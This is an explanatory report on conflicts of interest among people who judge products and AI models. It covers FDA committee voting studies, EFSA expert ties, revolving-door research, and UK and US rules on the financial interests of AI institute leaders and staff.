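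In January 2002, the FDA began requiring advisers at meetings about a particular product to disclose the type and approximate value of each financial tie, and whether it was with the sponsor (the company whose drug the committee was judging) or a competitor. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) compared meetings before and after the change. Disclosure of these details rose to 94% or more, but the rates of conflict and recusal hardly changed. The new policy did not require the competitor's name, and the share of disclosures that included it fell from 54% to 1%.

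### Votes on FDA committees

FDA committees vote in public, so researchers can compare members' votes with their financial ties. Lurie and colleagues read the transcripts of 221 meetings held from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting participant disclosed a financial conflict at 73% of the meetings, but committee members were recused in only 1% of their appearances. The research came from Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for better disclosure.

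To see whether exclusion would have changed the outcome, the researchers recounted the votes from 76 meetings with a clear yes-or-no question about a drug, leaving out anyone who had ties. The count became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at eight and no different at four. The other meetings had nobody to exclude. The winning side never changed, and many votes had been unanimous or nearly so, which left little room for a few members to affect the outcome.

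Excluding consultants to the manufacturers would have changed the result of the FDA's 2005 meeting on Celebrex, Bextra and Vioxx, which was not in the sample. Those consultants cast 93% of their votes in the drugs' favour, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without their votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

Members with any kind of tie were 10% more likely than colleagues at the same meeting to vote for the drug. Members with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely to do so, although a competitor would normally gain from a rejection. Ties to the sponsor had no detectable effect, but only 11 meetings were suitable for that test. Lurie and colleagues suggested that the FDA might already have screened out the people with the most serious ties to sponsors, and that a tie to any drug company might indicate a general sympathy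 with the industry.

Pham-Kanter (2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial interest was in the sponsor were more likely to vote in its favor than members with no ties. The odds ratio was 1.49, equivalent to raising a 50% chance of voting yes to about 60%. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like those with none. The effect was largest among people who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, with an odds ratio of 4.97, equivalent to raising a 50% chance to about 83%.

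*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, from the Milbank Memorial Fund, also found that committee members who owned shares only in the sponsor, or were paid to speak only for it, tended to vote more favourably. Two earlier studies, one of them commissioned by the FDA, had found no significant relationship, and Pham-Kanter attributed the difference to the newer study's larger data set. The results still call for some caution, because testing many types of tie will turn up a few that look important by chance. The distinction between exclusive and mixed ties is nonetheless useful for AI testing. A researcher who has worked for one developer and still owns its shares looks more like the exclusive case.

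FDA advisory committee votes are not binding. According to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, the agency followed them in most cases between 2010 and 2021, and when the two disagreed, the agency was more often the one favouring approval. A biased committee could therefore influence a decision but not determine it.

Recent research has examined committee members whom the FDA has watched less closely. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, looked at whether drug companies funded the advocacy groups in which these representatives were active. Lurie and colleagues had earlier found similar ties among members of the public who addressed the committees. In 32 of the 44 testimonies where patient groups disclosed an organisational conflict, the groups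 reported money from a company that the meeting could affect.

### Counting ties at the food agency

At EFSA, the dispute has been about how many experts have a conflict. In 2013 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found conflicts among 122 of 209 panel members, according to Research Professional News' *Conflict of interest remains on food safety panels* (2013). The group's *Recruitment Errors* (2017) put the share at 46% of 211 experts, down from 59%.

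Its researchers checked every interest in the experts' declarations and CVs. They counted a direct conflict if a regulated company had paid the expert or the expert's research team in the past five years, or if the expert had owned its shares. They counted an indirect conflict if the expert held a position in an organisation that got more than 20% of its funding from such companies. By these definitions, 26.5% of the experts had direct conflicts and 30.3% had indirect ones. The group first said that more than 16% had both, then corrected this to 10.9%, which fits the total.

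EFSA objected that Corporate Europe Observatory counted ties to companies anywhere in the agency's field, whereas EFSA looked for ties to the subject of the expert's own panel. EFSA (2013) gave the example of an animal welfare expert whose research on human nutrition is funded by companies, and saw no reason why this should impair the expert's judgement of animal welfare. In 2017 the agency added that the group would exclude scientists from several respected institutes and treated mere attendance at an industry-sponsored event as grounds for a ban, according to FoodNavigator's *EFSA defends independence as new data shows 46% of experts have conflicts* (2017).

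EFSA's objection is strongest for the indirect ties. The Fraunhofer Institute, a large German research organisation, gets at least 35% of its funding from the private sector, but a scientist there may not have worked on a company's project. The objection is weaker for some direct ties, such as that of the pesticides panel's vice-chair, who was receiving research money from the pesticide industry's European lobby group. EFSA's rules at the time already allowed this within the 25% cap. In the National Audit Office's terms, the 46% is a count of interests, only some of which were conflicts.

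The fall from 59% is also hard to interpret. The share on the nutrition panel fell from 85% to 48%, which could reflect better recruitment, but Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledged that experts might also have left more out of their declarations. An evaluation that went to EFSA's management board in December 2023 called the agency's system robust, but GMWatch, a campaign site, later reported that almost half of the 16 members of a newly appointed panel on genetically modified organisms were involved in developing genetically modified plants. These counts don't measure whether experts with ties reached different scientific conclusions from those without.

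### Where regulators work next

In 2016, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, two doctors at Oregon Health and Science University, published a small study of 55 FDA staff who had reviewed approved cancer and blood drugs between 2001 and 2010. They searched staff records, LinkedIn and company websites to find out where the reviewers were working. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 (about 27% of all 55) were employed by drug companies or consulting for them, according to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*. The true figure may be higher, because Bien and Prasad couldn't trace eight of the reviewers, according to Mezher (2016), in *FDA and the Public Interest*.

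The study tracked reviewers' careers but did not measure whether they judged drugs differently. Bien and Prasad wanted to include drugs that the FDA had turned down, but the agency keeps those documents secret. Joshua Sharfstein, formerly the FDA's second-in-command, told KFF Health News that so many people look at each decision that one reviewer could hardly act improperly without being noticed. He also saw a public benefit, since former reviewers can show companies what research the agency needs.

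The US patent office offers much better data, because one examiner largely decides each application and the office records the examiner's name. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018, revised 2024) linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. Most of these employers are law firms that file applications for inventors. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them, a difference of about 8 to 12 percentage points.

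Examiners also gave future employers broader patents. Examination usually adds about 65 words to a patent's shortest independent claim, and extra words normally narrow what the claim covers. Examination added about 12 to 14 fewer words when the examiner later joined the firm that had filed the application.

Research on other regulators has produced different results. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that studies of bank examiners have tended not to find this kind of favouritism. Law firms that defend companies in cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, hire the harsher government lawyers, perhaps because being tough demonstrates their skill. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) reviewed this literature and concluded that how desirable such moves are can vary by agency.

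### Bias or expertise

A cardiologist's understanding of a drug may lead them both to advise its maker and to vote to approve it. Most of the committee studies can't rule this out. Comparing members at the same meeting ensures they judged the same drug, but they may still differ in knowledge or in their general attitude to new medicines.

*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found that FDA committee members' expertise predicted their votes better than their finances did. Members with financial ties were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but significantly less likely under a broader one. The working-paper version, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, also found that average expertise dropped sharply after an act of Congress in effect excluded members with financial conflicts.

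That drop is a drawback of exclusion, but it doesn't show how biased the excluded members were, because exclusion removed their knowledge along with their ties. Lurie and colleagues were more optimistic about finding replacements, noting that seven of the 16 committees kept their conflict rates at or below 20%, though they did not measure how expert those committees were. Pham-Kanter's results are also hard to explain by expertise alone. Members with ties to several companies were less favourable than those with ties to one, but they should have been at least as favourable if ties merely indicated knowledge or sympathy with the industry. However, a doctor may choose to work with a single company because they already believe in its drug.

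The jar experiment does separate the two explanations. Advisers in every group had the same information, and the experimenters assigned their financial interests at random, so expertise cannot account for the inflated advice. Agencies can't hand out jobs and shares at random. Tabakovic and Wollmann came closest to an experiment, and they describe the difficulty with an equation:

*y* = *θx* + *η* + *ε*

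Here *y* is the protection that an examiner gives a firm, and *x* is how much the examiner wants to work there. The other two terms represent the protection the examiner believes the firm deserves, and *η* is the part that can rise and fall with *x*. An examiner might want to join a firm because its applications are good, and would then grant it more patents even if *θ*, the effect of wanting the job, were zero. Isolating *θ* requires something that changes *x* without changing *η*.

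The patent office helps by assigning applications more or less at random within small specialist units, so examiners can't pick easy cases from firms they like. Tabakovic and Wollmann then compared each examiner's decisions across different firms and ran several further tests:

- Examiners were lenient towards firms that might have hired them. In the version with the most controls, they granted 5.0 percentage points more patents to other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, and 8.5 points more to the employer itself.
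- The favouritism was stronger when jobs were available. It averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong private-sector hiring and 7.4 in weak years.
- Examiners who later left granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where they were also more likely to find work. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern.
- Later patents cited the favoured ones less. Patents that examiners granted to a future employer received 21% to 27% fewer citations, a common measure of quality. If the examiners had simply recognised good applications, citations should not have fallen.

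Chicago Booth Review's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?* cautions that the data alone cannot show the examiners' motives, and that a firm might hire an examiner because that examiner had treated it well. This would explain the extra patents for the eventual employer but not those for its neighbours, so the evidence for bias is fairly strong. Such bias does not require a bargain, since examiners may simply avoid annoying people they hope to work for.

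Examiners who later left also showed expertise, since the patents they granted, apart from those to future or likely employers, received about 6% to 9% more citations than their colleagues' patents. The examiners who moved to industry may have been better than average at the job but biased in a small part of it. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore warned against treating their results as sufficient grounds for a cooling-off period, which could discourage able people from joining the office. Recusing examiners from likely employers' applications would have fewer drawbacks, if the office could identify those employers.

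None of these studies covered people who test AI models. Repeating the patent study would require a record of who ran each test, what they concluded and where they worked next, but outsiders usually can't see who ran each test. The institutes also test few models, so even a complete record would contain few decisions. It would be more practical to run an experiment in which evaluators grade the same test results under different developers' names, including a former employer's. Expertise could not explain any difference in one person's grades.

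## The United Kingdom: the chair, the advisers and the staff since 2023

When Ian Hogarth became chair of the Foundation Model Taskforce in June 2023, he owned shares in four companies that fell within its work. He also stayed on as a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm. He agreed with Sarah Munby, the permanent secretary (top official) at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), what he would sell and which decisions he would leave to others. Matt Clifford, an investor who joined the institute's advisory board that November, later accepted a longer list of conditions as the prime minister's AI adviser. The institute's researchers work under general civil service rules, but much less is public about how those rules apply to them.

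### What Hogarth sold

The government announced Hogarth's appointment on 18 June 2023. DSIT promised in the notes to *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023) that he would give up personal holdings in companies that built foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind chatbots) or safety tools for them. It did not name the companies.

DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* names the companies. Anthropic and Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, build AI models. Conjecture is a London start-up that works on AI safety, and Lakera sells software that protects AI systems from attack. Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold a stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although DSIT considered it out of scope. DSIT gives no reason for the Faculty sale, but the sale meant that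 officials did not have to defend that judgement.

Hogarth appears to have kept his shares in Stability AI. DSIT discloses only that he "has made arrangements" to receive no personal financial gain from them. He may have promised to give away all the proceeds from the shares, or only any gain above their value in June 2023. In the second case, he could still lose money if the company failed, so he would have a reason to hope it did well. Either way, the holding is an exception to the agreement's first requirement, that the chair hold no investments directly related to the institute's work. Selling private shares may have been impractical.

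### The June 2023 price

The agreement fixed the sale price at the shares' value on the date Hogarth became chair, however long the sale took. DSIT said this was to ensure that he gained nothing from later events. In a hypothetical example, if a holding was worth £100,000 in June 2023 and £400,000 when he found a buyer, the buyer would pay £100,000 and Hogarth would give up the other £300,000.

Fixing the price is a good solution when private shares take months to sell. A chair waiting for a buyer normally has a stake in the company's success until the sale goes through. Because the price was fixed, nothing the taskforce did after June 2023 could increase what Hogarth received.

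The later gain went to whoever bought the shares, unless the buyers had agreed to pass it on. DSIT has not named the buyers, dated the sales or mentioned any such agreement, so the public can't tell who benefited. In Anthropic's case the gain could be large, because the company's value has risen so much since 2023. A sale to an unconnected investor would raise no concern, but a sale to a friend or business partner at an old price would be a valuable favour. If a developer had bought back its own shares, it would have received a discount from the chair of the body that tests its models. There is no evidence that either happened, and DSIT could settle the question by stating what kind of buyer each was.

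As DSIT describes it, the rule could also protect the seller from a loss. If the same holding had fallen to £50,000, selling at the June 2023 price would have left Hogarth £50,000 better off than selling at the market price. Few buyers would agree to pay double, but the wording does not rule it out. Clifford's January 2025 agreement avoids the problem by setting a maximum price instead of a fixed one.

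### Recusal, confidentiality and Plural

Hogarth also agreed to recuse himself from procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest. DSIT's summary of the main requirements does not mention decisions about testing, though a decision about whose model to test, or how to report the result, could easily affect a developer more than a government contract would. For three in-scope companies, this omission stopped mattering when he sold his stakes, but it may have continued to matter for Stability AI.

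Hogarth's role as a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm, was harder to deal with because partners choose which companies to invest in. He agreed to take no part in the firm's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. The recusal also covers any direct economic interest in such companies. He also promised not to share non-public information from the institute with his outside interests.

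The confidentiality promise does not stop Hogarth from using what he knows. Someone who has learned that an unreleased model is unusually good at writing software will still know it when a software start-up asks Plural for money. The start-up would probably be outside the institute's scope, so the recusal would not apply. To close this gap completely, Hogarth would have had to stop investing in technology companies, and the government might then have lost him as chair.

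The agreement makes an exception for funds in which Hogarth is a passive minority investor, presumably because such an investor does not choose the companies and may not know when the fund buys or sells. But the investor still makes money when a developer in the fund does well, and DSIT's summary gives no limit on the size of these holdings. The US National Institutes of Health, by comparison, let its senior officials keep no more than $50,000 in funds that specialised in their sector.

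Hogarth's declaration lists six directorships, one of them as chair of Phasecraft, a quantum software company. His spouse runs Supercritical, a start-up that works on carbon removal. Both also have investments in companies that DSIT judged to be out of scope and does not name. The most important judgement in the agreement is which companies count as relevant, and readers can see its result but not the list that officials worked from.

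### Sixteen months without a public declaration

On 12 September 2023 Hogarth appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee alongside Stability AI's head of public policy. He argued that governments should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework", according to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). He also said he had been told, on taking the job, to report to the prime minister and the science secretary, so Munby was supervising the interests of somebody who did not report to her.

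Ten days after the hearing, the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, asked the department how it was handling Hogarth's potential conflicts. Munby (2023) replied on 19 October that she had gone through his direct and indirect holdings in detail and that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the measures. She refused to publish the statement because it was commercially sensitive, but offered to meet Stowell to discuss it. She also wrote that they "are putting in place" mitigations for each holding, which suggests the work was unfinished after four months.

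Secrecy was defensible while Hogarth was still selling his shares, since buyers can offer less to someone they know has to sell, but that reason no longer applied once he had sold them. While the sales stayed secret, critics could not check whether his conflicts of interest had gone. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), published that October, reported an investigation by a group called The Citizens, which examined the backgrounds of the taskforce's members and warned of undue influence by private interests. A published list of Hogarth's sales would have answered part of that criticism.

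DSIT (2024) published the declaration on 18 October 2024 in a new collection of registers. Hogarth had then been chair for 16 months. The code of conduct for appointees like him requires them to declare relevant interests publicly, so the delay is hard to justify. DSIT updated the declaration in February 2025, and the last term of office it lists ended on 9 December 2025.

### Clifford and the freedom of information request

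Matt Clifford co-founded and ran Entrepreneur First, a company that invests in new technology businesses. He represented the prime minister in preparations for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The day after the summit ended, he joined the institute's advisory board, and he later became its vice-chair. From July to September 2024 he led a review that produced the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research.

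On 12 September 2024 someone asked DSIT for Clifford's and Saul Klein's declarations. Both men owned shares in Faculty and held posts in the department or its agencies. The requester also asked how many potential conflicts officials had identified for Clifford's review and how they had dealt with them.

In its *Response* (2024), dated 10 October, DSIT declined to send Clifford's declaration on the ground that it was already public. The department had put it online that same day. It released his appointment letter with parts blacked out and withheld the value of his shareholdings as personal data. It held no correspondence between Klein and the permanent secretary about Klein's declaration.

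DSIT also replied that it did not hold "a calculated total" of the conflicts identified in Clifford's case, and pointed to the "comprehensive and robust mitigations" that the permanent secretary had agreed. Without a list of conflicts, it is difficult to check that the mitigations covered all of them. For Hogarth, Munby had at least described a holding-by-holding review. The missing total does not prove that officials were careless, because a general ban on new investments works without a count of existing ones.

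DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, as updated in February 2025, lists 40 direct shareholdings, four more through a partnership, and six private funds. Reviewing each one would have taken a long time. One of the shareholdings is in Phasecraft, which Hogarth chairs, and one of the funds is called Plural Platform. Neither makes Clifford dependent on a developer, but they suggest that the institute's chair and vice-chair shared financial interests, which makes each of them less suitable to check the other's declaration.

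### The conditions of appointment

The declaration sets out 15 conditions, which Clifford accepted when he became the prime minister's AI Opportunities Adviser in January 2025. They cover companies whose main business, or a significant part of it, is developing AI applications, training models, making AI safety tools, teaching digital skills in the UK or building computing infrastructure. This scope is much broader than the one officials used for Hogarth, because an adviser on national AI policy can affect almost any of these businesses. But the restrictions on what Clifford could keep were looser.

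| | Hogarth, as chair | Clifford, as AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Existing shares in scope | Sell, with a separate arrangement for Stability AI | Keep, but no change in size without permission |
| Faculty | Sold, although out of scope | Sell as soon as reasonably possible |
| Sale price | Value in June 2023 | For Faculty, no more than the value at signing |
| Procurement | Recusal where he has a financial interest | Recusal from all public sector procurement decisions |
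| Passive fund holdings | Exempt | No changes if his share of any one company exceeds about £2,500 |
| Own investment firm | Recusal from Plural's decisions on companies in scope | Recusal from all Entrepreneur First investment decisions, until ten weeks after leaving |

Freezing a portfolio stops an adviser from trading on what they learn, but they still profit if government policy raises the value of what they already own. The freeze was probably the most DSIT could get, because few investors would sell dozens of stakes in private companies, at prices capped on the day they signed, for a one-year appointment.

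The requirement that Clifford sell his stake in Faculty shows how complicated a forced sale can be. If he could not sell within six months, he and DSIT would decide what to do next. The maximum price could come from the company's latest valuation. If that was more than 12 months old, Clifford and the company would set the maximum after discussing it with DSIT, so he would help set the limit on his own sale. He had sold the whole stake by 24 February 2025.

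Other conditions dealt with what Clifford might learn in the job. Entrepreneur First could not invest in any in-scope company that he had advised or coached since his appointment. The permanent secretary could release him early from this restriction and the ten-week one by confirming that he had no commercially valuable confidential information about policy in the sector concerned.

All 15 conditions apply to Clifford's job as adviser. The declaration lists no separate conditions for his seat on the institute's advisory board, although he had held it for more than a year. But DSIT wrote that it did not expect the vice-chair's role to conflict with the new appointment, and asked him to report any conflict that arose.

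### The Hakluyt Capital role

When DSIT published Clifford's interests in October 2024, it did not list his role on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, a £40 million investment fund focused on AI. He had joined the board that June, a month before he began the government's AI review. The fund is a spin-off from Hakluyt, an advisory firm founded by former intelligence officers.

Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* revealed the omission in January 2025, the month the prime minister, Keir Starmer, accepted all 50 of Clifford's recommendations. DSIT first told the newsletter that Clifford had left the fund, Hakluyt Capital. When the newsletter's reporters pointed out that the fund's website still listed him, the fund confirmed that he had stepped down only the previous week, after they had started asking questions.

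Clifford replied that the position was unpaid and that he had not attended any advisory board meetings or given advice on any AI company. If that is true, he had little or no financial motive to favour the fund. But the code of conduct also covers non-financial interests, and an unpaid seat advising an AI fund is a relevant interest for someone writing the government's AI policy.

The newsletter understood that Clifford had told DSIT about the role and that the department had left it out of the public register. DSIT did not explain why. A spokesperson said that Clifford had "declared all relevant outside interests with the department in full" and that the permanent secretary had arranged mitigations. The statement is consistent with the newsletter's account, which would make the department responsible for the omission. Ian Blackford, a member of the Committee on Standards in Public Life,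 which advises the government on ethics, called it a "failure of government".

DSIT also left out the companies that Clifford part-owned through Entrepreneur First, apparently because it regarded the information as commercially sensitive. One was Accurx, which had earned at least £27 million in four years selling software to the National Health Service. Entrepreneur First held about 12% of Accurx on behalf of Clifford and other investors. Clifford said he had never been involved in health policy related to the company's work. The February 2025 declaration lists him as an unpaid director of Accurx but does not mention this stake.

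The same declaration has "None declared" under previous roles, with no mention of Hakluyt Capital. If Clifford did tell the department about the role, this entry is wrong. Either way, readers of a DSIT register can't distinguish an interest that was never reported from one that officials chose not to print. A note that the department had withheld some interests, and why, would fix this without revealing anything sensitive.

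### A new employer while still in post

A much larger conflict arose in 2026, while Clifford was still chair of ARIA. Officials learned on 31 July that he intended to take a job at Anthropic. The science minister, McDonald (2026), later told Parliament that in August they had agreed mitigations that would let him hold both roles. Clifford would stay out of ARIA decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and safeguards would prevent the company from benefiting from what he learned at ARIA. ARIA was already paying Anthropic for a commercial licence, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

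The public heard about the job on 2 September. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called it a clear conflict of interest two days later in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage through recusal. Clifford resigned on 6 September but agreed to stay for a two-month handover. During the handover, officials banned new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic, and ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was applying the mitigations.

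Neither McDonald's reply nor the civil service guidance answered Onwurah's question about the limits of recusal. The guidance requires managers to remove every actual conflict, but it counts recusal as a way of removing one, however many decisions the person has to miss. ARIA funds a lot of AI research, so a chair employed by an AI company would have had to recuse themselves often. The EU's medicines agency, by contrast, bars current drug company employees from serving as experts. A fixed rule against working for an AI developer while holding a post like the ARIA chair would have spared officials a month of negotiation over an arrangement that lasted only days after it became public.

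McDonald asked officials to look for ways to strengthen conflict-of-interest procedures in the new business and science department. The AI Security Institute is not part of that department.

### The rules for staff

Munby told the Lords committee that the taskforce followed the same conflict-of-interest procedures as the rest of DSIT. Computer Weekly reported in 2023 that the taskforce's early team included people who had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and several AI safety research groups.

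The Civil Service Code, which has its legal basis in a 2010 act of Parliament, requires civil servants to act with integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. Section 4.3 of the Civil Service Management Code sets more specific standards of propriety, which departments must include in their procedures and staff handbooks. Neither code was written with AI companies in mind, and the practical detail comes from Cabinet Office guidance on outside interests.

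The guidance grew out of the Cabinet Office's *Letter from the Cabinet Secretary* (2021), in which the head of the civil service promised in April 2021 that all senior officials would make annual declarations. The UK government published the full version in June 2022 and last updated it in November 2024. Of the public bodies in the National Audit Office's survey, 71% had changed their systems in response to the guidance.

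Several of the guidance's categories apply directly to people who test AI models:

- Staff must declare shares in any business that their team, their directorate or, where appropriate, their whole department has an interest in. The UK government sets no minimum value. The institute as a whole has an interest in every major developer, so even a small holding in one should probably appear on a researcher's form.
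- They must declare all paid outside work, whether or not it seems relevant, and get their manager's approval if it might affect their job. The guidance warns that work drawing on the same knowledge or skills will probably create a conflict, which would cover most AI consultancy.
- Besides earlier jobs, they must declare close working relationships that might be relevant, especially in their first years in the civil service.
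- They may need to declare interests that would let them profit from confidential information. A tester who sees an unreleased Google model may learn something that would affect the share price of its parent company, and dealing on such information can be a serious crime.

These rules have no threshold for declarations, so they are stricter than the American ones about what staff must declare. They are more lenient about what staff may keep, because they don't ban any shareholding outright. If a researcher's shares create an actual conflict, the manager can change the researcher's duties or take the researcher off a test instead of requiring a sale.

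Hogarth therefore had to sell his shares in Anthropic, while no published rule requires the same of a researcher who tests Anthropic's models. This makes some sense, because a chair deals with all the developers and can't recuse himself from the institute's main business, whereas a researcher can move to another company's model. But the researcher is closer to the evidence and decides which results to examine further.

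### Who decides, and secondees

Each department must nominate a senior official, usually the human resources director, to keep line managers' judgements consistent. Disagreements can go to the permanent secretary, who may consult the Cabinet Office, but the department's decision is final. The institute joined the Cabinet Office in 2026, so the department that gives this outside advice now also employs the researchers.

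Conflicts of interest involving senior staff can go directly to the permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant. In May 2026 an MP asked how DSIT was handling the interests of Suzanne Ashman, a venture capitalist whom it had recruited as a civil servant to run the government's Sovereign AI Fund. The minister, Narayan (2026), answered in *Sovereign AI Fund* that Ashman would stay out of decisions that overlapped with her personal or financial interests, and that the permanent secretary had agreed the arrangement, but did not list the interests. These details might not have become public without the MP's question.

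Secondees, who are on loan from other organisations, go through a similar process, and civil servants who go out on loan must also make a fresh declaration. The risk of a conflict is greater with a secondee than with a new recruit, because a secondee usually still has a job at the home organisation and expects to return to it. For someone on loan from a developer, the employer would be a current interest, and the guidance's requirement to remove actual conflicts would be hard to meet if that person tested the developer's models. The requirement could be much easier to meet for a secondee from a nonprofit. One of Clifford's relatives, for example, was seconded to DSIT from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

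### Grant reviewers

The institute also funds outside research, and the people who judge applications may know or work with the applicants. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funder, covers such conflicts in its *Declaration of Interests policy*, which applies to reviewers, who assess applications, and to members of funding panels. It also has separate guidance for assessors. Reviewers and panel members must declare relevant interests as soon as they notice them, including any interests of close family that they know of. A manager then decides whether there is a conflict, agrees any mitigation and records the decision.

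A UKRI employee who fails to declare an interest may face disciplinary action. An outside reviewer can't be disciplined in the same way, but UKRI can end the reviewer's appointment, and the reviewer may have to pay for any losses that third parties suffer as a result. Serious cases can lead to prosecution.

This policy governs UKRI's own funding decisions. The institute does not appear to have published which rules its grant reviewers follow, or whether it has adopted UKRI's. Publishing this would be simple, and applicants have good reason to want to know, since a reviewer may be a competitor or work with a developer whose model the research would criticise.

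### What the public can see about staff

The Cabinet Office has slowly widened what it publishes about senior officials. In May 2023, *Cabinet Office to create register of senior civil servants' second jobs* (Trendall, 2023) described its plan for an online register. The Cabinet Office's *SCS Declaration of Paid Outside Employment Privacy Notice* (2024), issued 17 months later, covers the publication of all senior civil servants' paid outside employment, but not their voluntary roles or shareholdings. An institute director who did not sit on the departmental board could therefore own a large stake in a developer without it appearing in any register.

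The institute does not appear to have said anything publicly about its staff's shareholdings, and its website has no register of interests that is easy to find. The page with de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), posted on 30 November, links to only one site policy, on privacy, and still describes the institute as part of DSIT four months after the move. The institute may well have good internal rules, perhaps stricter than the general guidance requires, but there is no public information on how many researchers own shares in a developer, whether any had to sell, or how often managers have taken somebody off a test.

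Freedom of information requests are unlikely to reveal individual cases. In its reply about Clifford, DSIT treated shareholding values and the names of officials below the senior grades as personal data, and most of the institute's researchers are probably below those grades. The institute could publish the number of staff with shares in each major developer and the number of recusals each year. With a staff of about 200, these totals would not identify anybody if the institute combined very small figures.

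ARIA already publishes more about staff below the leadership. Its *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* covers the board and the people who run its research programmes, and ARIA undertakes to update it every quarter. One programme director's entry lists unpaid advice to the AI Security Institute and a consultancy for Survival and Flourishing, which funds work on AI safety. A list of shareholdings would miss that philanthropic tie. ARIA collects details of personal shareholdings but does not publish them, so the register would not reveal a stake in Anthropic either.

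In September 2026 the government appointed Jade Leung, the institute's outgoing chief technology officer, as its vice-chair. Leung had previously worked at OpenAI and was about to take up a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) discloses the fellowship but does not mention financial interests or mitigations, although Hogarth's announcement in 2023 had included a short note on both.

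## The United States: federal ethics law applied to the institute at NIST

In the United States, a tester who owns shares in a developer and works on its model may be committing a federal crime, whereas in Britain a manager decides what to do about the shares. The offence is in section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, a conflict-of-interest law that Congress passed in 1962. It covers the executive branch, from cabinet secretaries to junior researchers.

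Agencies can add their own bans on staff owning certain shares, as the FDA and the NRC have done. The Commerce Department, NIST's parent, does not appear to have issued one for shares in AI companies. A researcher at the US centre can therefore legally own millions of dollars' worth of shares in an AI developer, provided they stay away from work that affects the developer and the department does not order them to sell.

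### What the criminal law forbids

Section 208 bars employees from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter if they know it will have a direct and predictable effect on their own finances. The penalties are fines and up to a year in prison, or up to five years for a wilful breach. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) explains the terms with worked examples.

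A particular matter is a decision or action that focuses on specific people or companies, or on a small, identifiable class of them. A regulation that applies only to meat packers qualifies, but a workplace safety rule for every employer in the country does not because it affects too large and varied a group.

Much of the US centre's work involves named companies. Its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic cover testing their models, and the centre also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Negotiating such an agreement is clearly a particular matter, and testing one company's model almost certainly is too.

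It is harder to say whether a test has a direct and predictable effect on the company's finances. There must be a real possibility of an effect, though its size doesn't matter. A serious finding could lead a developer to delay a launch. A tester might still argue that the result will not change what the company is worth, because companies take part voluntarily and the centre has stopped publishing its test reports. But nobody knows the result before the test begins, so an ethics official would be wise to assume an effect.

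Taking part includes supervising someone else's work on the matter, so a team leader can't avoid the ban by delegating. Minor involvement doesn't count. In one official example, a personnel specialist who owns $20,000 of stock in a company her agency is investigating may still tell the investigators how many staff they can hire.

### Whose interests count

The law treats the financial interests of an employee's spouse, minor child and general business partner as the employee's own. It does the same for the interests of any organisation where the employee is an officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee, and of anyone with whom they are negotiating about a future job. A tester who opens job talks with a developer must therefore stop working on matters that affect it, even if they own none of its shares. Hoping for a job there is not enough to trigger the ban.

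Whether a spouse's job at an AI developer creates a conflict of interest depends partly on how the company pays. The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees federal ethics rules, explains in *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024) that a spouse's salary creates a conflict only if the matter would affect the spouse's job, pay or benefits. A spouse's shares are treated as if the government employee owned them. AI companies commonly pay in shares, so most testers married to a developer's employee would have to avoid testing that company's models.

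Parents, adult children, siblings and friends are not on the list. British civil servants have to declare the relevant interests of close friends, but American criminal law does not require officials to recuse themselves because of a friend's shares.

### Small holdings, before and after a company lists

Small holdings of publicly traded shares are exempt from the ban. The limit depends on the kind of work and applies to what the employee, spouse and minor children own together:

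- For a matter that involves specific companies, the limit is $15,000 across all the companies taking part.
- If the matter also affects companies that are not taking part, such as a competitor of the one under review, the limit is $25,000 across all the affected companies.
- For a matter that affects a whole class of companies, such as a regulation, it is $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in total.

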